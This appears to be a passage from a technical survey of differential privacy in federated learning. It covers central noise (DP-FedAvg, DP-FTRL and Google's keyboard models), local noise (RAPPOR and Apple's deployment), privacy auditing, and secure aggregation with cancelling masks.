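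*Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) reports that a malicious aggregator can perfectly recover batches of up to 4,096 records, while the earlier method it uses for comparison failed at 64. The attack works on images and on tabular data, which hospitals and banks hold. Honest-but-curious aggregators struggle to recover a few dozen records perfectly, so a malicious aggregator can attack batches roughly a hundred times larger.

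How serious this threat is depends on whether clients would notice it. Guo and colleagues call these attacks impractical because clients can detect the changes to the model, and Du and colleagues rate tampering as the least realistic of their six assumptions. Wang and Li (2025) work on such detection methods for clients in *Hear No Evil*. Anyone who compares the model with the agreed design should easily spot an inserted layer of unusual size, and a hospital with its own engineers could make that comparison in every round.

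But clients can detect an altered model only if they inspect it. Phone owners do not inspect the models their phones receive, and the software that could do so typically comes from the operator of the aggregator. Clients that check the model also have to recognise each new way of altering it, whereas noise that a client adds itself bounds the leakage from any model it receives, including one altered in a way nobody has anticipated.

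## Central differential privacy, with noise added by a trusted aggregator

The trust that central differential privacy asks of clients buys accuracy, because one dose of noise per round can hide every client in it.

### The algorithm, step by step

The best-known version is DP-FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced for next-word prediction. Each round works as follows.

1. The aggregator selects each of the N clients independently with probability q, so a round has n = qN clients on average.
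2. Each selected client computes its update as usual and clips it to a length of at most C.
3. The aggregator adds up the clipped updates.
4. It adds to every entry of the sum an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σC.
5. It divides the noisy sum by n and adds the result to the parameters.
6. An accounting program records the privacy loss of the round.

The aggregator divides the sum of client updates by the expected number of clients. Dividing by the number that actually participate can double the sensitivity, because removing one client would then change both the sum and the divisor. McMahan and colleagues found that training converged equally well with either divisor, so they kept the expected number.

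After the aggregator divides the noisy sum by the number of clients, n, each parameter of the average carries noise with standard deviation σC/n. The noise falls in proportion to 1/n because the aggregator adds it only once and scales it to C, the most a single client can move the sum, which doesn't depend on n. If each client instead added independent noise of the same size to its own update, the noise in the average would have standard deviation σC/√n, which is √n times as large.

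In the experiments on Reddit posts, rounds of 100 users with C = 20 and σ = 1 would have added noise of 0.2 to every parameter, enough to destroy the model. Training slowed slightly once the noise exceeded about 0.012. With C = 15, a round needs 1,250 users to bring the noise down to that level. With 5,000 users the noise falls to 0.003, and the private model was nearly as accurate as the one trained without privacy.

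Accuracy seems to depend much more on the noise in the average than on n, so a developer can test a private model with less compute by training with few clients per round and proportionally less noise. Xu and colleagues checked this on Google's keyboard models. Rounds of 500 phones with σ = 0.54 and rounds of 6,500 phones with σ = 7 both leave noise of about 0.0011C on the average, and final accuracy was similar or slightly better in the larger rounds. But ρ is inversely proportional to the square of σ, so each time a phone contributes to a noisy sum, it adds about 168 times less to ρ in the larger rounds.

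### Amplification by sampling

Larger rounds also have the drawback of increasing ε. On the Reddit data, with σ = 1 and 5,000 rounds of training, ε was about 2.0 for 1,250 users per round and 4.6 for 5,000. DP-FedAvg relies on most clients being absent from most rounds to keep ε low, and larger rounds make each client more likely to take part.

Someone who studies the output of a round does not know whether a particular client was in it, and this uncertainty adds to the protection from the noise. This effect is privacy amplification by sampling. If a round is (ε, δ)-private for the clients in it, and each client was included independently with probability q, then for the whole population the round is (ε′, qδ)-private with

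ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

Pillutla and colleagues point out that the formula behaves very differently for small and large ε. For small ε it gives roughly qε; for example, q = 0.001 reduces a per-round ε of 1 to about 0.0017. For large ε it only subtracts about ln(1/q), so with the same q, ε = 10 becomes 3.1.

Hiding which randomly sampled clients take part in each round can greatly reduce ε over a whole training run. McMahan and colleagues calculate that with a million clients, 1,000 per round and σ = 1, ε is 1.28 after 1,000 rounds, at a δ of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a billion clients, ε would stay between 0.84 and 0.88 from the first round to the millionth. With a million clients, if an observer knew who was in each round and every client took part exactly once, ρ would be 0.5, which converts to ε ≈ 6.

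All this requires the aggregator to draw clients at random from the whole population, which it can't do with phones. Phones become available mostly at night, and which ones do depends on their owners' habits. McMahan and Thakurta give the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available. The aggregator can use all of them, in which case the selection isn't random and the privacy loss is high, or it can pause training until more become available.

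*Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a scheme in which each available client, such as a phone, decides at random whether to join a round and tracks its own privacy loss, without needing to know how many other clients are available. McMahan and Thakurta considered an earlier scheme of this kind, random check-ins, but it would have required complex changes to Google's production system, and it too needs a large number of available phones.

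Amplification also works only against observers who do not know which clients took part. An aggregator that picks the participants knows who they are, as *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025) notes. In that paper's scheme, clients decide at random whether to take part, and the analysis assumes that the server sees only the combined update and the number of messages.

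Researchers often claim privacy amplification that their sampling method does not justify. Pillutla and colleagues describe a common practice of shuffling the data into fixed batches, as ordinary machine-learning software does, but reporting the ε for independent random sampling. They consider this unacceptable in real applications. The two procedures give measurably different protection, so a better proof could not eliminate the difference.

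### Correlated noise across rounds

After t rounds, the parameters equal the starting values plus the sum of t noisy averages. McMahan and Thakurta explain that training depends much more on the accuracy of this running total than on the accuracy of any single update. With independent noise, the error in the total grows with √t. The aggregator can slow this growth by subtracting, in later rounds, some of the noise it added earlier.

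In a two-round example, the aggregator releases x₁ + Z₁ and then x₂ + Z₂ − ½Z₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums of clipped updates and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent noise with the same standard deviation. The noise in the sum of the two releases is ½Z₁ + Z₂, which has 1.12 times the standard deviation of Z₁. If the noise were independent between rounds, the ratio would be 1.41.

The subtraction weakens the privacy guarantee. An observer can add half of the round 1 release to the round 2 release and obtain ½x₁ + x₂ + Z₂, which contains x₁ again under fresh noise. A client that took part only in round 1 can therefore shift the first release by C and this combination by ½C, for a combined distance of √1.25 · C ≈ 1.12C. To keep the same guarantee, the aggregator has to raise the noise by 12%. The noise in the total is then 1.12σC after round 1 and 1.25σC after round 2, compared with σC and 1.41σC for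 independent noise.

The gain grows with the number of rounds. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which arranges the rounds as the leaves of a binary tree. Each node holds the sum of the rounds below it, plus its own noise. The running total after seven rounds is the node for rounds 1 to 4, plus the node for rounds 5 and 6, plus the leaf for round 7. When the model moves to the next total, the noise of any node it no longer uses is in effect subtracted.

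In a tree of 2,048 rounds, each contribution appears in 12 nodes, so every node needs √12, or about 3.5, times the usual noise, but no running total combines more than 11 nodes. The noise in the total peaks at about 11.5σC in round 2,047, compared with 45σC for independent noise. The tree is noisier in the early rounds, with 3.5 times as much noise in round 1.

Matrix factorisation generalises the tree. Put the sums of the rounds into the rows of a matrix G, and let A be the matrix with ones on and below the diagonal, so that AG lists the running totals. Then split A into two factors, A = BE, and release

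B(EG + Z) = AG + BZ,

where Z is independent noise. The columns of E determine how strongly one contribution shows up, and therefore how much noise Z needs. The rows of B determine how much of that noise reaches each total. In the two-round example, both factors have ones on the diagonal and ½ below it. Independent noise is the case where E is the identity matrix. An optimiser can search for the pair with the smallest error instead of settling for the tree.

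DP-FTRL does not require clients to be selected at random, and its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the order in which they appear. On a standard small-image dataset, Pillutla and colleagues report that correlated noise without any sampling outperformed independent noise with amplification at ε of 3 and above. With amplification, which requires random sampling, correlated noise outperformed independent noise at every ε.

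### How often a client takes part, and how far apart

The figures above assume that a client takes part only once. If it takes part in both rounds of the example, with updates that point the same way, it shifts the first release by C and the combination by 1.5C, or 1.80C overall. After the aggregator raises the noise to match, the total after two rounds has noise of 2.02σC, so the cancellation does slightly worse than independent noise, which would have given 2.00σC. Pillutla and colleagues prove more generally that if a client may take part in every round, no correlation can reduce the worst error in the totals below that of independent noise.

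Correlated noise therefore needs a limit on how many times a client takes part and a minimum number of rounds between its appearances. The gap matters because overlapping traces add up before the accounting squares them. If k contributions leave separate traces, they use k times as much ρ as one, but if they all fall into the same node of the tree, they use k² times as much there. The conference version of the DP-FTRL paper did not account for one user contributing several times to the same node. Kairouz and colleagues later published a correction, which raised the ε at which DP-FTRL overtakes independent noise with amplification when training makes many passes over the data.

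Population size constrains both limits. The gap between uses of the same phone is at most the population divided by n, the number of phones per round, because by then every other phone has been used. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, the gap is at most 153 rounds, so a run of 3,000 rounds may have to use the same phone 20 times.

If ten hospitals train together and all take part in every round, neither technique helps, because there is no random selection to exploit and no gap between the rounds each hospital joins. The hospitals have to accept more noise, fewer rounds or a larger ε.

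### Google's keyboard models

Google first trained a keyboard model on phones with clipping and noise in 2020, using DP-FedAvg. It could test whether the model had memorised particular phrases, but it could not state a meaningful privacy budget because phones were not sampled at random. The Spanish model that McMahan and Thakurta announced in February 2022 used DP-FTRL instead. A timer limited each phone to taking part at most once every 24 hours. This kept its appearances at least 313 rounds apart, so it could take part at most seven times in the 2,000 rounds. The model had a privacy budget of ρ = 0.81 and was better than its DP-FedAvg predecessor.

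Xu and colleagues then trained models for other languages and countries. Those in the table all used σ = 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round, so the differences in ρ come from which phones took part and when.

| Next-word model | Estimated phones (millions) | Rounds | Most appearances of one phone | Fewest rounds between them | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US (with secure aggregation) | 15 | 1,360 | 2 | 622 | 0.25 |
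| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 0.35 |
| German, Germany | 3.24 | 930 | 4 | 212 | 0.48 |
| English, India | 7.72 | 1,290 | 6 | 170 | 1.14 |
| English, US | 13 | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 |

The range comes from how often a phone contributes to the same tree node. With σ = 7, one contribution to one node gives ρ = 1/98. A phone that joined the 1,360-round US run twice, 622 rounds apart, appears in 11 nodes each time. The two appearances share only the largest node, so ρ is (10 + 10 + 2²)/98, or about 0.25. In Portugal, all eight appearances of a phone can fall within the first 512 rounds, and the node that sums those rounds then contributes 8²/98, or 0.65, alone. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the US model has ε = 4.49 and the Portugal model has ε = 13.69.

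For Spain, Google lengthened the timer from 24 to 144 hours and first trained the model on public web text, and ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35. In a British English test, training on public text first shortened the later training by about 1,000 rounds. Adjusting C automatically was less successful, partly because the tree requires a constant C and has to restart whenever C changes. The German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds with automatic adjustment, and Google used a fixed C for the final models.

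The models did well enough in live tests to launch. Users in five European countries accepted 3% to 8% more suggestions than with the older non-neural models. The US models roughly matched a neural network trained without differential privacy, with an acceptance rate 0.3% to 0.4% lower.

Later changes improved either the noise or the pattern of participation. Xu and Zhang report that replacing the tree with matrix factorisation lowered ε for the Spanish model from 5.37 to 3.42, with the same number of phones per round. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system in secure hardware that collects encrypted data first and schedules it afterwards. For an English model at 5,000 rounds, this cut the maximum number of appearances from 8 to 3 and widened the gap between them from 561 rounds to 1,822.

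### What the guarantee assumes about the aggregator

All of these budgets depend on an operator "trusted to correctly implement the mechanism", as Xu and colleagues put it. In practice, the system must clip every update, add the noise, keep no raw updates and release only noisy results. The consequences depend on which of these requirements it fails to meet.

Faulty clipping weakens the privacy guarantee only for clients whose updates it misses. If an update enters the sum at twice the assumed length, that client's ρ is four times the assumed value, and a client whose update has no length limit has no guarantee. Other clients keep their protection because the noise hides each client's update whatever the rest send. Likewise, the timer runs on the phone, and if a phone does not follow its timer, only that phone's guarantee weakens.

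If the aggregator adds too little noise, everyone in the round has weaker privacy. Halving the intended noise quadruples ρ, and with no noise, successive models reveal the exact average update. The noise must also stay secret, but to cancel earlier noise the aggregator must store it or be able to regenerate it. Google's software tracks the noise and adds only its change to the model, which avoids storing exact sums. However, anyone who steals both the noise and the sequence of models can compute those sums.

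Keeping raw updates does not change the published ε, because ε describes only what the aggregator releases. The guarantee does not show whether an archive of updates exists, and any such archive has no protection. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked Gboard's next-word model and recovered typed words from a user's updates with high accuracy, even when the phone trained in small batches. They could also reconstruct the word order, and so the sentences.

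The easiest mistake for a well-meaning operator is to release results that the privacy guarantee does not cover. Google's guarantee covers the whole sequence of noisy updates, including every intermediate model that phones receive, and anything computed from those alone. It does not cover a model saved without noise for debugging or an error rate calculated from clients' raw data. A crash can also leak information if the aggregator repeats the round with fresh noise and releases both versions. An observer can then average them, and ρ for that round doubles. For this reason, Daly and colleagues designed their new system to refuse restarts from any point before the last released result.

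In Google's stated budgets, Xu and colleagues also did not count the privacy loss from tuning the training settings or from choosing which version of the model to launch, although live tests on users informed that choice.

Daly and colleagues write that in Google's earlier system, phone owners could inspect the software on their own devices with substantial effort, but could not verify what the server did.

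## Local differential privacy, with noise added on each client

When phone owners cannot verify what a server does, their phones can add the noise themselves. This is local differential privacy, and it leaves far more noise in the model than adding noise on the server.

### From survey answers to model updates

The idea comes from surveys. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed that people answer sensitive questions with some deliberate randomness, so that they would have less reason to lie. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a version with two coin flips, using the question "Are you a member of the Communist party?" The respondent flips a coin in secret and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "Yes" or "No" according to the second flip. The answer is true 75% of the time, so any single "Yes" is deniable. The pollster can still estimate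 the true share of members as about 2(Y − 0.25), where Y is the share of "Yes" answers. If 40% answer "Yes", for example, about 30% are members.

A randomised procedure M that turns a client's input into a message is ε-locally differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible messages,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Local differential privacy limits how much the distribution of a client's message can change with the client's data. In the survey, members say "Yes" with probability 0.75 and non-members with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. With Gaussian noise, the bound also includes a small additive δ, as in the central definition.

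Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, interpret ε as a limit on how accurately an observer can guess a client's input. An observer who knows that the input was either x or x′, with equal odds, will guess wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε). This bound is 25% at ε = ln 3 but only 0.005% at ε = 10, which is almost no protection against this kind of guess.

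In training, a client's message depends on the current model, which depends on what other clients sent earlier. The definition by Duchi and colleagues allows each message to depend on all the earlier ones, and requires the privacy inequality to hold whatever those were.

### Hiding an update or hiding one record

The definition gives a client-level guarantee if the input x is the client's whole update, but many researchers use "local differential privacy" for a weaker, record-level guarantee. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation*, for example, defines it only for pairs of datasets that differ in one sample.

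van Dijk and Nguyen (2023), in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy*, explain how much noise a client running DP-SGD must add to its sum of clipped gradients for the weaker guarantee. If every batch has exactly m records, swapping one record removes one clipped gradient and adds another. The sum can then move by 2C, and the noise needs a standard deviation of 2Cσ. If the client instead decides independently for each record whether to include it, the relevant change is a single extra gradient and Cσ is enough, as long as the attacker does not learn the batch size.

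Noise that hides a single record distorts a client's update much less than noise that hides the whole update, because the client's other records help outweigh the noise. A hospital that sums 500 clipped gradients needs only enough noise to hide one of them, whereas a phone that hides its entire update has nothing to average over before sending it.

Some experiments add noise on each client but state no privacy guarantee. *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025) has clients clip their updates and add Gaussian noise, but it does not compute ε or δ. With strong noise, accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower than when each client trained alone.

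### One round with local noise

The simplest algorithm starts like DP-FedAvg, with each client training on its own data and clipping its update to a length of at most C.

1. The client adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation 2Cσ to every entry, since two clipped updates can lie 2C apart.
2. It records the privacy loss, ρ = 1/(2σ²), and refuses further requests once its budget runs out.
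3. The aggregator averages the noisy updates and adds the result to the model.

The aggregator does not have to add any noise of its own, since whatever it does with the messages is post-processing.

### The cost in accuracy

Suppose 10,000 clients train a model with a million parameters, with C = 1 and σ = 5. One round has ρ = 0.02, which gives ε ≈ 1.1 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

Under central differential privacy, the aggregator adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the sum and divides by 10,000, leaving noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 on each parameter. The useful signal is at most about twice that. If every update has the full length of 1 and points the same way, the average has length 1, or 0.001 per parameter when spread evenly over a million parameters.

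If each client adds the same amount of noise to its own update, averaging the 10,000 updates reduces the noise by a factor of only √10,000 = 100. This leaves noise of 0.05 on each parameter, 50 times the signal. Hiding the replacement of a client's update with any other possible update doubles the noise to 0.1.

| | Central | Local, before doubling | Local, hiding any replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
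| Noise on each parameter of the average | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Length of the whole noise vector | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Best-case length of the average update | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clients per round for noise of 0.0005 | 10,000 | 100 million | 400 million |

The doubling comes partly from the definitions, since a central guarantee that covers replacement would also need twice the noise. The factor of 100 remains under either definition and grows with the number of clients.

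Running more rounds helps, but it requires either more clients or a larger privacy loss per client. If the signal always points the same way, it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the noise grows with the square root. At the doubled noise level, the two are equal after 10,000 rounds. If no client takes part twice, those rounds require 100 million clients. If the same 10,000 clients take part in every round, each client's privacy loss reaches ρ = 200, or ε ≈ 305.

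Chen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Amplification via Compression*, state the gap in general terms. For n clients, d parameters and small ε, the squared error of the average is proportional to

d/(n²ε²) for central and d/(nε²) for local differential privacy,

leaving out logarithmic factors and the terms in δ. Doubling the number of clients therefore cuts the central error to a quarter but the local error only to a half. In the example, the squared lengths of the noise vectors before doubling are 0.25 and 2,500, a ratio of exactly n.

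### Why a better algorithm does not close the gap

A client can do better than adding Gaussian noise. *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a method, developed at Apple, that treats the direction of the update separately from its length. To send the direction, the PrivUnit procedure divides all possible directions into a "cap" of those close to the true one and the rest. With probability p it picks a random direction from the cap, and otherwise it picks one from outside. It then rescales the result so that the average over many messages is correct. A second procedure rounds and randomises the length.

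If a fraction q of all directions lies outside the cap, any given direction inside it is more likely than one outside by a factor of

p/(1 − p) · q/(1 − q),

and PrivUnit is ε-private if this factor is at most e^ε. With a small ε the cap has to cover almost half of all directions, so a single message conveys very little. A large ε allows a narrow cap around the true direction.

PrivUnit's squared error per message is proportional to d/ε² for small ε and d/ε for large ε, whereas Gaussian noise gives d·ln(1/δ)/ε². PrivUnit is therefore a clear improvement at moderate ε. But *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that no other locally private method with an unbiased average has a lower error than PrivUnit with simple averaging, so designing better messages can't recover the missing factor of n.

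Bhowmick and colleagues explain why local privacy is harder to achieve than central privacy. When a trusted server averages over thousands of people, one person usually has little effect on the result, and a central algorithm can use this to add less noise. A single client's message depends entirely on that client, so the noise has to cover the largest update the client could have sent, even if the actual update is small. They also describe ε as roughly a limit on the number of bits a message can convey about the client's data, so at ε = 1 an update with a million parameters can convey only about one bit.

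In a simulation with 500 parameters and 100,000 people, the models were no better than random guessing unless ε was at least about 62, one eighth of the number of parameters. Changing the step size did not help.

For some tasks the gap is even wider. In *What Can We Learn Privately?*, Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) proved that local algorithms can learn exactly the problems that can be learned from approximate averages over the population. One problem that does not reduce to such averages is parity, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of yes-or-no attributes contains an odd number of "yes" entries. A central algorithm can learn parity with a modest amount of data, but a local one needs an amount that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Federated learning works by averaging updates, so it avoids the exponential penalty but not the factor of n.

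### Two values of ε for the same noise

The noise that clients add also protects them from people who see only the combined result, and this protection is stronger than the local guarantee by the factor of roughly √n that Cyffers describes. If each of n clients has a local budget of ε, the released sum has a central budget of roughly ε/√n.

If each of 10,000 clients adds independent noise with standard deviation 10 to its message, the noise in the sum has standard deviation 1,000. Replacing one client's update moves the sum by at most 2, so the noise multiplier is 500 for the sum, compared with 5 for a single message. As a result, ρ falls by a factor of 10,000, from 0.02 to 0.000002, and ε falls by a factor of about 100, from about 1.07 to 0.011.

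The larger number still applies to the aggregator, which sees each message separately, and the smaller one applies to people who see only the released model.

The rule also explains some alarmingly large local ε values in the literature. For 10,000 clients, a local ε of 100 corresponds to a central ε of roughly 1. The rule is only approximate at such values, because ε grows faster than 1/σ once it is large. If the clients together add just enough noise to match the central example, each message has ρ = 200 and ε ≈ 305, while the rule gives 107.

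Cyffers argues that if two servers are equally secure, one should not reject a local algorithm with a budget of ε√n in favour of a central one with a budget of ε. This is a fair point about the finished model, but a trusted server can also do things that a collector of noisy messages cannot, such as removing outliers or estimating the sensitivity more tightly. Cyffers acknowledges that these can bring real improvements.

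### Is the local guarantee more robust?

Adding noise on each client before it sends its update is meant to protect the client's privacy regardless of what happens to the update afterwards. Under central differential privacy, the server can still inspect every client's model, according to *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026). The operator may do so deliberately, someone may break in, or a court may order the operator to hand over its records. Local noise remains in place in all of these cases. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) adds that the local model's trust assumptions are easy to explain to ordinary users, and that an operator without raw data has a lighter legal and technical burden.

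The premise that exact updates leak private data is sound, although attacks work much better on text and small images than on large photographs. The other premises need more qualification.

The argument for local differential privacy is strongest for breaches and court orders, because central differential privacy protects clients from a thief or a court only if the operator has deleted their updates, and clients cannot tell whether it has.

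Phone owners usually run the operator's software, so an operator willing to misuse exact updates could also ship an app that adds less noise. Such changes need not involve bad intentions, as in Apple's collection of usage statistics. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) found that the privacy settings were in configuration files on the device. They warned that Apple could weaken the guarantee without anyone's knowledge or consent. In a test version of iOS 11, the permitted daily privacy loss was already at least 29 higher than before.

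But the example also shows an advantage of local noise, because outsiders could discover the change. Tang and colleagues used a decompiler and a debugger on an ordinary Mac, and took the iPhone settings from a jailbroken phone. They could not have examined Apple's servers in this way. However, they had only the compiled program and found it difficult to verify that the randomisation as a whole was correct.

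The guarantee for one message is permanent, but a client reveals more as it sends more messages. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that if someone answers the survey question 100 times with fresh coin flips and says "Yes" 75 times, the probability that the truth is "No" is about 10⁻²⁴.

Their remedy is for the device to randomise its answer once, then store and reuse the result. This works as long as the true answer stays the same. In federated learning, a client has a new model and a new update in every round, so it cannot simply repeat an old message. With σ = 5, ε grows from about 1.1 after one round to 3.5 after ten, 12.5 after a hundred and 53 after a thousand. Amplification by sampling does not lower these figures for the aggregator.

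Phones can still have a good guarantee if the population is large. A phone that takes part three times in the whole run, the maximum for Google's Spanish-language model for Spain, would reach ε ≈ 1.9. Ten hospitals that take part in every one of several hundred rounds would have a far larger ε with σ = 5. To match the phones, they would need much more noise, with only ten hospitals to average it over.

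Dishonest clients are a separate problem, and against them local noise tends to make matters worse.

### Large ε and protection against reconstruction

Operators can recover the lost accuracy by raising ε, and researchers often do. *sqSGD* (2022) uses large values because small ones risk low accuracy in models with many parameters. Bhowmick and colleagues used much larger values. Their budget for the direction of each update ranged from 50 to 500 for handwritten digits and from 100 to 10,000 for next-word prediction, with another 10 for the length. The larger values gave results close to training without privacy, but the smaller ones could still cause a substantial loss of accuracy.

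With ε = 50, a message can be 5 × 10²¹ times as likely under one input as under another, so an observer who has narrowed a client's data down to two possibilities could guess correctly with near certainty. Bhowmick and colleagues accept this, arguing that a curious employee usually starts with little idea of what the data look like and that the system should prevent that employee from reconstructing them.

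The argument rests on a simple inequality. If an attacker could guess the data to a given accuracy with probability p before seeing the message, the probability afterwards is at most e^ε · p. For data with many independent details, p is so small that even a large ε leaves it negligible. Suppose the attacker wants to recover the direction of a vector of k numbers, has no prior knowledge of it and would be satisfied with a correlation of 0.5. Then the probability of success is at most

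e^(ε − k/8).

With k = 10,000 and ε = 500, the bound is e^(−750), effectively zero. With k = 1,000, the exponent is positive, so the bound does not rule out success with probability 1.

Cyffers gives an everyday example of the same effect, in which a phone reports one of 3,790 emoji by randomised response. At ε = ln 3, the phone sends a wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. To send the right one 75% of the time, as in the coin survey, it needs an ε of about 9.3. An ε that would be alarming for a yes-or-no question is therefore comparable to an accepted survey technique when there are thousands of possible answers.

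The bound's weakness is its assumption that the attacker knows little about the data in advance. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so the bound becomes useless at ε ≈ 9.2, and whether a patient has a certain disease has only two possible answers. Photographs are far from random vectors, so an attacker with a good image generator starts with much better guesses than the calculation assumes. For text, Bhowmick and colleagues recommend that a client take part only once it has many varied messages to combine, since the content of one short message is easier to guess.

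In addition to local noise with a large ε, they have the server clip the messages and add central noise, which gives the finished model an ε between about 1.8 and 3 for an assumed population of ten million users. They consider a small ε essentially the only effective protection against a powerful outside attacker. The strong guarantee therefore again depends on the server, while the local noise adds protection by making it harder for employees to reconstruct a user's data.

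### Deployments at Google and Apple

Local differential privacy has been most successful at collecting usage statistics. According to *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026), Google, Apple and Microsoft use it widely for this. For federated learning, Chen and colleagues describe the trusted server as one of the most common arrangements. The difference makes sense given the error rates, because a statistic such as the share of users with a certain setting has few parameters and may draw on millions of devices.

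Google's RAPPOR, from 2014, was one of the first large systems to use local differential privacy. The browser converts a value, such as the address of the user's home page, into a string of bits, a few of which are 1. It randomises every bit once and stores this permanent noisy version. It then randomises the stored bits again for each report, so that an observer can't use them to track the user. Google's servers compare the totals for each bit with a list of candidate values to estimate how common each value is.

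When Erlingsson and colleagues described RAPPOR, Google had deployed it on a limited scale in Chrome, among users who had agreed to send statistics. RAPPOR helped Google detect malicious software that changed people's browser settings.

Even simple counts need a lot of data. At ε = ln 3, Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that detecting a value shared by 1% of users takes a million reports, one shared by 0.1% takes 100 million, and one shared by 0.01% takes 10 billion. In a test on 10,133 Windows computers, they collected 186,792 reports of running programs and identified ten programs, including a malicious one, each accounting for at least about 2.5% of the reports.

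In that test, ε was 1.07 for a single report of one program and would approach 4.4 if a computer reported the same program indefinitely. But each computer sent about 18 reports. If those named different programs, basic composition gives a total ε of about 20 for everything the computer reported, even in a single round of collection.

Apple announced its local differential privacy system in June 2016 and said little about its privacy settings. Tang and colleagues found that each item a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2, which is in line with the academic literature. They then added up the daily ε permitted for each of the four applications Apple first announced.

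| Type of data | ε per item | Items per day | Daily ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The allowance renewed every day, and unused amounts carried over. The permitted total ε reached 480 after 30 days by basic composition and could keep growing without limit. Macs did not yet collect the links, so their actual maximum was 6 per day. The reports carried no user or device identifiers, which would make it harder to connect one person's reports over time, but Tang and colleagues left open how much this reduces the privacy loss. Cyffers uses the case as an example of how a small advertised ε can hide a much weaker guarantee.

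These findings cover macOS 10.12 and the iOS versions of 2016 and 2017. Apple could have changed the settings since then, so the figures are evidence of how a local guarantee can erode, but they may not describe current iPhones.

### Measuring the actual leakage

An auditor can test a local system by choosing two inputs, running the randomisation many times on each, and trying to tell from each message which input produced it. The minimum error rate for these guesses is 1/(1 + e^ε), so if only 10% are wrong, ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If the system's stated ε is 1, there is a bug in the system or an error in its privacy proof.

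*Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Arcolezi, 2023) introduces LDP-Auditor, an auditing tool for protocols that estimate how common each value is. It covers devices that report repeatedly or report several attributes, where the stated ε for one message is least informative. *KV-Auditor* (2025) extends auditing to key-value data.

Both tools handle statistics like those RAPPOR and Apple collect, not updates of a million parameters. Large budgets are also harder to audit. To show that ε is at least 8, an attack must be wrong less than 0.034% of the time, and confirming a rate that low takes thousands of runs. An audit gives only a lower bound on leakage, because a better attack might find more. Tang and colleagues instead used a debugger to confirm that the probabilities in Apple's code matched the stated ε for emoji and new words.

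## Hiding single updates from the aggregator

Local noise reduces accuracy so much because each client has to hide its message without help from the others. Three methods let clients get close to central accuracy without showing the aggregator their individual updates. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates. Shuffling conceals who sent which message. Secure hardware runs the aggregation inside a part of a processor that the operator cannot read.

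### Masks that cancel in the sum

Bonawitz and colleagues at Google developed secure aggregation for federated learning in 2017. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the aggregator sums the masked updates.

Suppose three clients hold the updates 5, 12 and 7, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock wraps around at 12. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 38, clients 1 and 3 share 71, and clients 2 and 3 share 64.

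| Client | Update | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 38 + 71 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | − 38 + 64 | 38 |
| 3 | 7 | − 71 − 64 | 72 |

The messages add up to 124, which wraps around to 24, the sum of the three updates. A single message reveals nothing, because to someone without the masks every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely. In real training, each pair of clients needs one mask per parameter and generates them all from one short shared secret. Clients also round their updates to whole numbers to make the wrap-around work, and this rounding affects the noise and the length of the messages.

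If client 3 loses its connection before sending, the other two messages add up to 52 instead of 17, because nothing cancels the masks 71 and 64. To prepare for this, each client splits its secrets into pieces and gives one to each of the other clients. If enough clients remain, they can pool their pieces and recover the missing masks, which the aggregator then subtracts.

With this repair, an aggregator could receive client 3's message, claim that client 3 dropped out, and use the recovered masks to calculate 72 + 71 + 64 = 207, which wraps around to 7, the client's update. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask of its own. For each client, the remaining clients help remove either the shared masks, if it dropped out, or the second mask, if it finished, but never both.

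### Splitting the noise among the clients

Under distributed differential privacy, each of n clients clips its update, adds its share of the noise, with variance σ²C²/n, and then masks the result. With 10,000 clients, C = 1 and σ = 5, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every parameter, compared with at least 5 under local differential privacy, and the average is as accurate as under central differential privacy. This noise alone hardly protects a client's message, so the guarantee depends on the masks and on the other clients' noise.

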